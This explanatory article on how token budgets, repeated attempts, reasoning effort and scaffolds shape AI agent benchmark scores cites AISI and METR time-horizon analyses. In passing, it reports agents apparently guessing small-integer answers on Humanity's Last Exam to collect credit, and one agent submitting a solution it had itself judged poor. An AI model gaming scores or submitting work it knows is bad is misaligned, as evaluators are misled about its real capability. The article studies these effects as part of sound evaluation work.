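The HealthBench figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had to convert the test's partial-credit scores into successes and failures. In related analyses, they counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median, and the 50% success rate for single runs suggests that they did the same here. If so, the 28-point gain is an increase in how often at least one of ten answers reaches the median, not a 28-point improvement in the advice.

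Grading errors may account for some of the gain too. A small language model graded the HealthBench answers. On a sample where two stronger models agreed, its scores were more than 0.2 too high for 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but they would do so in an ordinary average, not in pass@10, which keeps the best of ten results. A grade that is too high can therefore create a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference.

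Grading errors are much less likely to explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In a similar check, the grader accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. Even with 100 submissions per question, errors at that rate would add at most about 5 points to the score.

Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones on all five tests. On TerminalBench, the newer model had the smaller gain in 13 of the 15 pairs of models, and on SWE-Bench Pro in 10 of 15. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 80% of tasks can gain at most 20 points. But a ceiling can't explain why GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. These models seem to make better use of a long run.

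Six models and twelve FrontierMath problems are too few to establish the pattern. If it holds, an evaluator who reports pass@10 at a fixed total budget will find a smaller gap between old and new releases than one who gives each model a single long run.

Agents can also share their work instead of running separately. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly small model with a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs and exploiting software faults. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

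Wang and colleagues explain this by the average and spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. The best of ten teams therefore beats the best of 100 separate attempts if teamwork raises the average by more than about one standard deviation and the spread stays the same. A single large team may have a high average but makes only one attempt. The method depends on a program that scores every attempt, so it has the same limits as pass@k.

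### Submitting again within a run

Most tests accept one submission per run. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and gave feedback on correctness in half the runs. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try something different. The table shows how far success rates rose from the first submission to their highest level.

| Test | Average gain in points | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
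|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents' score rose from about 24% to 50% with feedback and to about 33% without it. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other test where feedback made a statistically significant difference.

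On both of these tests, successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on average than successful runs without it, which suggests that feedback helped mainly by keeping agents from settling on a wrong answer.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing. Agents made many short attempts on it and needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could solve by trying each option, but an agent could similarly guess an answer that is a small whole number.

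Whether such feedback exists in real use depends on the work. A programmer can run the code, and a mathematician can run a proof checker. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback realistic in such cases and less so for open-ended expert questions. Even in software, an agent that is told the hidden tests have passed has more information than most programmers have about their own work. Someone with an unanswered scientific question has no answer key, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is a poor guide to what that person would get from a larger budget.

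The gains without feedback also reflect lenient scoring, because any correct submission earned credit and the agent never had to choose one. HealthBench scores dropped when only the last submission counted, because agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some tests.

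More submissions help only while the agent keeps producing new answers. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the failed runs ended because the agent kept repeating essentially the same answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found the same pattern across 27 combinations of methods, models and tests. Models that revised their own answers often stayed close to a poor early attempt, and bringing in a different model helped them move away from it. The study didn't include frontier models.

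Agents can waste extra turns in a similar way. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict outcomes such as which papers would be cited most, with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Most models improved with more messages, and Claude models gained the most. But 29% of the runs analysed hit the limit, and in more than half of these the agent had been repeating itself without making progress.

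### More reasoning before each action

Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and extra high. Providers implement it in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that learn to follow a keyword and others whose software cuts the reasoning off at a limit. Two models set to "high" can therefore use very different amounts of compute, so comparing models at the same setting doesn't match their compute budgets.

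*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested the setting on agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It used 50 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of this skill, and 52 from OSWorld2, its harder successor.

| Model and test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | 91.6% | 91.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld2 | 35.3% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
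| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | 33.6% | 57.6% | 59.6% |

On OSWorld, medium effort doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's cost and left its score at 91.6%. The test probably limits the score, since GPT-6 Astra's best was also 91.6%. On OSWorld2, medium effort added almost 25 points, but high effort added only 0.2 more and raised the cost by another 72%. An evaluator who tested only on OSWorld would conclude that this model gains nothing from extra reasoning.

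Gemini 3 Flash Preview became better and faster with more reasoning. At medium effort it generated 4,125 tokens per task, compared with 1,598 at low effort, but needed 33 steps instead of 56 and finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched reasoning off. On easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many model calls without reasoning as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Reducing the reasoning in each call can therefore increase the compute used per run.

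At the top of the effort scale, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved. With one run per task, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time if the two settings were equally good, so the result is not evidence that the extra effort did harm. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals also occurred about as often as expected by chance. There is stronger evidence that higher effort costs more. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

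Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a checker rejects the result. On TerminalBench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% at fixed top effort to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get. The method also needs a reliable checker, which many users don't have.

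Higher effort often changes what an agent does as well as how long it thinks. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve machine-learning algorithms. At the lowest effort, only 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, while the rest adjusted things like settings and logging. At the highest effort, 64% changed the algorithm. With one scaffold, the typical number of experiments rose from 4 to 16 and the cost per task from $1.69 to $34.60. The extra reasoning helped largely because agents attempted more ambitious changes.

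High effort can also lower a model's score. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that it raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Some of the paper's tasks contain a problem in the shared files that nobody has been asked to deal with. On the tasks of this kind that Kimi could solve when working alone, its success rate fell from 52% to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problem.

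In other cases, extra effort makes very little difference. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, a difference well within the margin of error. Rewording the instructions helped more.

### When longer reasoning makes an answer worse

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy comes from tests designed to produce that effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A typical prompt has a statement about an apple and an orange, then one about probabilities, then the question of how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it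 reasoned at length. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then returned to the distraction.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first set-up, they told the model how much to reason, and in the second, they collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the second set-up but did not fall in the first. A model may write more when its reasoning goes wrong, so the length of R1's answers could be an effect of the error rather than its cause. The Opus 4 result is stronger evidence because it appeared in both set-ups.

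In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

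Later studies have tried to find when longer reasoning starts to do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the point at about 2,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Wasted tokens lower a score only when the token budget is tight, while losing a right answer lowers it at any budget.

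If the best amount of reasoning differs between models, a comparison at one setting can measure one release near its peak and another well past it. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning per call at the level where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, and used that cap for all six models on all five tests. The best level for one test may not be the best for the others or for the next release. Evaluators can check by trying several effort levels for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main runs.

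## How the budget changes the measured pace of progress

AISI's estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months comes from runs of at most 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the horizons are longer and also grow faster from one release to the next. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI concludes that a fixed budget understates the pace of progress as well as the level of capability.

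AISI reasons that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a token cap stops agents mainly on the longest tasks. Newer models are better at turning extra tokens into successes. The same cap therefore lowers the measured performance of each new frontier model more than that of the last, which makes the measured trend too flat. The evidence is strong for some of these steps, but for others it comes from only a handful of models.

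### How token use grows with task length

AISI measured how many tokens a task needs by its cheapest success, so that wasted tokens would affect the result as little as possible. The runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025 for METR's software tasks, and from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 for the cyber tasks. The minimum number of tokens *T* rose as a power of the human time *t*:

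*T* = *c* × *t*^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

AISI's rule of thumb, which runs from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to billions for a week, would require token use to grow as task length to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. Even on the most generous reading, where a minute of work takes just under 10,000 tokens and an hour takes exactly a million, the exponent is 1.1. AISI may have meant ordinary runs, which probably waste more tokens on long tasks than the successful runs that use the fewest. But the rule also fails on AISI's own tests, where Claude Mythos Preview never needed more than 2.5 million tokens for any of the six cyber tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours.

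The fitted exponent has two opposing biases, and nobody has shown which is larger. The data omit tasks that no agent solved, including any that need more tokens than the evaluators allowed. Leaving out the most demanding long tasks makes the exponent too low. Long tasks also have fewer successes to choose from, and the lowest token count among three successes is usually closer to the average than the lowest among fifty, which makes the exponent too high.

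*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives some independent support. It compared the tokens each model generated per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, using a public collection of mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. The prediction was that tokens would grow faster than human solving time, giving an exponent above 1, because a less efficient searcher should fall further behind as problems get harder. Most of the exponents were below 1. The whole 90% interval was below 1 for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the interval for GPT-5.2 extended only slightly above 1. The fit for each model included only problems it already solved fairly reliably, so the results don't cover problems near the edge of a model's ability.

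An exponent near 1 also affects how to interpret a larger budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, up to a certain task length, agents use more tokens on longer tasks for the same reason that people use more hours, and their cost stays at a roughly constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond that length, each further gain takes more and more tokens. More capable models reach this point at longer task lengths. A budget cap below that point stops the agent before it finishes the task.

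### Which tasks the cap stops

A tight cap acts roughly like a cut-off. It would lower the success rate on every task a little if agents succeeded at random moments, but in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies little between runs on a logarithmic scale. Their study seems to be the technical paper AISI had announced on how capability curves break down by task.

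If nearly all of an agent's successes on a task come after 4 to 8 million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million gives it a score close to zero, while a cap of 10 million has almost no effect. Ten short runs therefore can't replace one long run on such a task. The success rate on each task rises steeply at a different token budget, and averaging these steps produces the smooth curve for a whole suite. The token cap probably caused GPT-5.5's only failures on AISI's six longest cyber tasks, since they disappeared when AISI lifted it.

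But the number of tokens a task needs doesn't always closely track how long it takes a human. "The Last Ones" takes an expert only 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as the six long cyber tasks, but it needed at least 12 times as many tokens as Mythos Preview used on any of them. This may be largely because "The Last Ones" is a connected series of steps, while the others are self-contained puzzles. So on average, a token cap first stops the tasks that take humans longest, but there are large exceptions.

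Many failures on long tasks also have causes other than the cap. An agent that has misunderstood a task, for example, won't succeed just because it gets another 20 million tokens. On Project Euler, the chance of success fell steeply as the time humans needed rose, even though the cost per success grew slowly. The study concluded that reliability limited the models more than the effort each answer took.

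### What newer models do better

A newer model can score higher at a large budget for three different reasons. McFadyen and colleagues separated them by looking at individual tasks:

- Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all.
- Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach.
- Token efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to do so.

The reach figure includes only tasks that the model solved in at least two runs, to keep out lucky successes. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task in each run has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, but only a 2% chance of solving it at least twice.

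For each test, they then estimated how the three quantities changed with a model's release date. In simplified form, the equation for reach and reliability is

*y* = *α* + *β*₁*g* + *β*₂*π* + *β*₃*gπ* + error

Here *g* is the release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart, and *π* measures how easy the task is, based on the other models' success rates. *β*₁ is the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, and *β*₃ shows whether that change is larger on easy or hard tasks. For token efficiency, *y* is the base-10 logarithm of the tokens used in a typical success. On the cyber tasks, *β*₁ was −0.599, so the newest model used about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25).

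The table converts the coefficients in this way. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Test | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per success | Output tokens, tasks all models solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | −32%* | – |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | +22 | −75% | −60% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% | −39% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | +7%* | −7%* |
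| HealthBench | +10 | +1* | −49% | −37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% | −22% |

Reach improved on all six tests, reliability on five and token efficiency on four. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach improved more on harder tasks, which a low cap is most likely to affect.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, so a model that has become more efficient could look as if it hadn't. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, such as 27 of the 71 cyber tasks and 71 of the 100 in SWE-Bench Pro. The last column gives the results. The four tests that had shown savings still did, and Humanity's Last Exam still showed none. FrontierMath had only four problems that every model could solve, too few to analyse.

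McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is true across the six tests, but it understates the role of token efficiency on the cyber tasks, which AISI uses to estimate its horizons. Using 60% fewer tokens on the same tasks is like having 2.5 times the budget, though the comparison is rough because the efficiency figures count only output tokens while the budgets count all tokens. This saving helps most when tokens are scarce, so a low cap can exaggerate how much efficiency contributes to a new model's progress while missing gains on long tasks.

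Reach and reliability are also harder to separate than the table suggests. In five runs, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task passes the two-success rule 26% of the time. If the next model has a 40% chance, it passes 66% of the time. This is a gain in reliability, because the older model could already solve the task, but much of it would be measured as a gain in reach.

To measure directly how much each model gains from a larger budget, McFadyen and colleagues found the budget at which its success rate first passed 5%, then calculated how much that rate rose with each further tenfold increase in budget. They compared these slopes with release dates using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper slope than every older one and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.94 on the cyber tasks, 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.2 on SWE-Bench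 Pro, and close to zero on the other two tests.

The cyber result, based on ten models, is strong. The correlations of 0.6 come from six models each, and one at least that high would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. So newer models clearly make better use of extra tokens on AISI's cyber tasks, probably do on some other technical work, and show little sign of it elsewhere. AISI gives a plausible reason in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Earlier agents lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly produced more failed work.

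Progress was also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Chance probably explains some of this. If two equally good models each solve a task half the time, and each gets five runs, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. If 30% of a suite's tasks were like that and the models always scored the same on the rest, the newer model would appear worse on 11% of all tasks. The 30% at the top of AISI's range would be much harder to explain by chance. Averages such as the time horizon can rise quickly while performance on a particular user's task stays the same or gets worse.

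### Two hours or fourteen

AISI calculated 80% horizons for its cyber tasks at different token budgets. For the lower budgets, it counted a run as a failure if the agent hadn't succeeded before reaching the cap. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Over the past year's releases, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

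A horizon trend that is 60% steeper has a doubling time that is 37.5% shorter. The slope is the number of doublings per month, so multiplying it by 1.6 divides the doubling time by 1.6. This would reduce AISI's 4.7 months to 2.9 months. That is an illustration rather than AISI's own estimate, because the 4.7-month figure covers releases since late 2024 and the comparison of slopes covers only a year.

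Working backwards from the frontier horizons at these two rates shows how the gap would have grown:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 20 minutes | 49 minutes | 2.4 |
| AISI's latest frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 |
| Growth over the year | 5.9-fold | 17-fold | |

In this example, measurements at the low cap missed slightly more than half of the horizon at the start of the year and six-sevenths of it at the end. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the 4.7-month trend, so growth at the low cap was probably faster over that year. If so, the gap at the start would have been smaller than 2.4-fold.

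Better token efficiency alone might not produce this pattern. In a July note on ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) considers the case where each new model needs a fixed fraction of the tokens its predecessor needed, which would shift its whole capability curve to the left. If the horizon rises as a power of the budget, this shift multiplies the horizon by the same factor at every budget, so the doubling time is the same at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead improve most at large budgets, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any budget. AISI's steeper trend fits that view.

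The size of the gain also shows that a shortage of tokens wasn't the only obstacle. If the agents had failed only because they ran out, AISI's exponents imply that 20 times as many tokens would have extended the horizon by a factor of 20 to 72, but it grew only sevenfold. On average, each doubling of the budget made the horizon 57% longer, so the agents needed more tokens per hour of human work as the tasks got longer. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from tasks the agents would have failed anyway.

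A sevenfold improvement is still large. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises, but it ends at about 30 minutes, well below 2 hours. Their finding also concerns METR's software tasks rather than cyber tasks.

### How far to trust the steeper trend

A horizon of 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite behind the 4.7-month estimate. AISI at first could not calculate horizons without the low cap, but later did so with a penalised fit, which looks for the best curve while penalising extreme values. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, an ordinary fit can put its horizon almost anywhere, while a penalised fit gives a finite estimate that depends partly on the size of the penalty.

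METR used a penalised fit for its horizons until March 2026, when it corrected this as a mistake. AISI may have a better reason to use a penalty, because it has few failures to work with. But the choice of method can matter a lot near the top of a task suite. When METR tried other reasonable curves, some of them doubled the 80% horizons of recent models.

The size of the difference between the trends is sensitive to such errors. Suppose the true frontier horizon at 50 million tokens was 7 hours instead of 14, and everything else in the table stayed the same. The horizon would then have doubled 3.1 times during the year instead of 4.1, and the trend would be only 21% steeper than at the low cap, where the horizon doubled 2.6 times. If the true horizon was 28 hours, the trend would be about twice as steep as at the low cap. A real trend line uses more than two points, so one bad estimate would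 affect it less. Still, AISI's finding that the trend is steeper at the higher budget is much more secure than the figure of 60%.

The trend also rests on few data points. AISI's cyber data cover about a year of releases, and only frontier models count towards the trend. AISI earlier tested the trend by leaving out one model at a time, but that check covered only releases before Mythos Preview. It therefore doesn't show how much an unusual result from the newest models, whose time horizons are the hardest to measure, could shift the trend.

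The low-cap figure is puzzling too. Mythos Preview solved every task of 8 hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, yet AISI estimates that the frontier's 80% horizon at that budget is roughly 2 hours. Either the best models' remaining failures were mostly on shorter tasks, or the 2 hours comes from the trend line rather than from the best model. If failures don't become more common as tasks get longer, a single horizon describes the results poorly.

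Cutting off long runs may also exaggerate the effect of the budget, because agents that know their limit may work differently. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR noticed that some models' scores jumped just before the budget ran out, because the scaffold reminded them to submit. If AISI's agents would have worked faster under a real limit of 2.5 million tokens, their low-budget horizons are too short and the sevenfold gain is too large.

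### Why software horizons may change less

METR's software results give much less reason to think that larger budgets would lengthen horizons. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, the most it had used up to that point, but described the effect of the added tokens as "modest beyond 5M tokens". It concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

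METR tested this more directly with Claude Opus 4.5. Its usual budget for that model was 8 million tokens, and the curve didn't clearly level off when the model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed, according to its February note on coding tools (METR, 2026). This agrees with the tiny gain from extra tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, and AISI acknowledged that its cyber findings might not hold for all software work.

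The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. AISI's comparison starts at 2.5 million tokens and covers 4.3 doublings of the budget, while METR's test with Opus 4.5 starts at more than three times that level and covers only two doublings. Much of the gain AISI saw could come from the first few doublings, which METR's usual budgets already include. The tasks also differ in that a hacking agent usually gets clearer feedback than one that repairs software.

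METR's results therefore suggest that tight budgets didn't flatten its software trend much up to late 2025. They are weak evidence about later models, since both tests used models from November 2025 with horizons of a few hours. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs, Claude Opus 4.7 was given budgets of up to a billion tokens and completed work that would take an engineer weeks. Such tasks are longer than any in the suite METR used for its tests. A budget that was generous for a model with a 5-hour horizon could easily be too small for one that can work through a 50-hour task.

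### The case for a low cap

AISI keeps its low cap so that results stay comparable over time and the best models don't solve nearly everything. In its July note, METR accepts the second as a legitimate reason to fix a budget. When two models both score 98% with plenty of tokens, a tighter limit can show which is better. METR also says a single score is fine when performance levels off early, because the choice of budget then hardly matters.

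*CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model for cybersecurity, also argues mainly from comparability. The paper argues that a score on Cybench without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Its own test allows one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning on each of 171 subtasks from 40 hacking challenges. The paper accepts high-budget scores as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that developers often publish them without the token limits, scaffold details and number of attempts needed to reproduce them. This is a good reason to state the budget and use the same one for every model, but a weaker reason to choose one as small as five steps, since a budget of 50 million tokens can be fixed and published just as easily.

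Cost is a better reason to keep the budget small. The full evaluation in Jorgensen and colleagues' study takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens per model. They found that 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, combined with a statistical model of each task's curve, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new release is better than the last may not need the large budget.

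Runs with small budgets are much less useful for measuring the new release's capability. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks new models will solve from limited data and older models' results. Those tasks matter most to someone worried about cyberattacks, and the researchers conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the budget for single runs.

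Raising the cap from year to year creates a different problem, because the trend then mixes better models with bigger budgets. In the illustrative table, an evaluator who used 2.5 million tokens in the first year and 50 million in the second would see the horizon grow 41-fold, from 20 minutes to 14 hours. That would imply a doubling time of 2.2 months, faster than the trend at either budget. To avoid this, evaluators need to rerun the older models at the new budget or cut the new runs off at the old one. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, so it can continue the low-cap series while also estimating what the models can do with more tokens.

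Evaluators could also set a different budget for each task. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* suggests letting an agent spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until its tokens cost more than a human would for the same task. Under the first rule, a run has no stopping point if performance never levels off. The second rule gives longer tasks larger budgets, which addresses the main fault of a fixed cap. For example, at a million tokens per hour of human work, a 15-minute task would get 250,000 tokens and a 12-hour task would get 12 million. If the tokens needed rise no faster than human time, as AISI's exponents suggest, this limit would be no tighter on long tasks than on short ones.

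## Scaffolding and elicitation as confounds

A comparison between two models is unfair if one has a better scaffold, even if both have the same token budget. If a company improves its scaffold between two releases, the newer model may get credit for the improvement.

### Three things behind one score

A score depends on what the model can do, what the scaffold adds or takes away, and how much of the possible performance the evaluator managed to bring out. Suppose a company's old model solves 60 of 100 software tasks and its new model solves 70. The old scaffold showed the agent only the first 2,000 characters of each test report, so the agent often missed the error message at the end. The company fixed this before it tested the new model. An outside evaluator then runs both models in both scaffolds:

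| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 70 |
| New model | 60 | 70 |

The new model is no better than the old one on these tasks, and the whole gain comes from the scaffold. The company couldn't have known this, because it never ran the old model in the new scaffold.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs and finds that the new model often stops to ask for permission, although nobody is there to answer. Adding one sentence to the prompt raises its score to 76. The model has the same abilities and tools as before, but the evaluator has elicited more from it. If nobody tries the same sentence with the old model, the six-point lead may reflect only unequal effort.

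Sometimes the gain belongs to neither the model nor the scaffold alone. Suppose the old model scores 60 in the old scaffold and 62 in the new one, while the new model scores 61 and 70. The new model is then one point better in the old scaffold and eight points better in the new one. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, handles such cases by splitting scores into four parts, which we can write as

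score = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α*ₘ is the effect of the model, *β*ₕ is the effect of the scaffold, *γ*ₘₕ is how well that model and scaffold suit each other, and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs. The study's "harness share" is the fraction of the total variation that comes from *β* and *γ*. It is 68% in this second example if repeated runs always give the same score.

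### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR nearly ran this experiment when it replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it built in 2023, with Inspect. It ran five models on its original tasks in both systems, which used different scaffolds and prompts. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
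| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

Each model's Inspect estimate lies within its Vivaria interval. This is weak evidence that the two systems are equivalent, because the intervals mostly measure how much a horizon might vary with different tasks, and both systems used the same tasks. METR therefore used paired t-tests, which compare a model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

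If the two systems were equivalent, at least two of five independent tests would be significant only about 2% of the time, so METR reasonably concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger percentage than o3's, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The effect also depended on the tasks. When METR ran three of the models on its revised suite, their horizons were almost the same in both systems. GPT-4o's was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119, so o3 no longer did worse in Inspect.

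Shifts of this size barely affect a long trend but can greatly change the comparison between neighbouring releases. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, about eighteen months, the horizon grew 31-fold in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect, which gives doubling times of 3.6 and 3.3 months. From o3 to Sonnet 4.5, it grew by 30% in Vivaria and 110% in Inspect, then by 137% and 65% from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

### Swapping only the scaffold

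METR's scaffolds are fairly simple, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding tools, so METR might be underestimating the models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this on the revised suite. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

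METR compared the scaffolds using the same kind of bootstrap it uses for its confidence intervals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's own scaffold but isn't statistically significant.

One likely reason Claude Code and Codex showed no large advantage is that people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed its four-step plan and submitted its solution despite having identified it as poor. METR thinks small changes to the products could improve results moderately. It also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work better in Codex. The comparison therefore rules out a large advantage for the products as tested, but not for better-adapted versions.

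In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. A rerun typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No scaffold led on average across the models.

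Some combinations of model and scaffold still affected scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. In 34 of its runs, the model's reply hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue, which Claude Code does. All but one of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was the best scaffold, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, so the ranking of scaffolds can depend on the model.

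A better scaffold can help a lot when it removes a serious obstacle for the agent. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens. A modified scaffold shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With this scaffold, the agent fully solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

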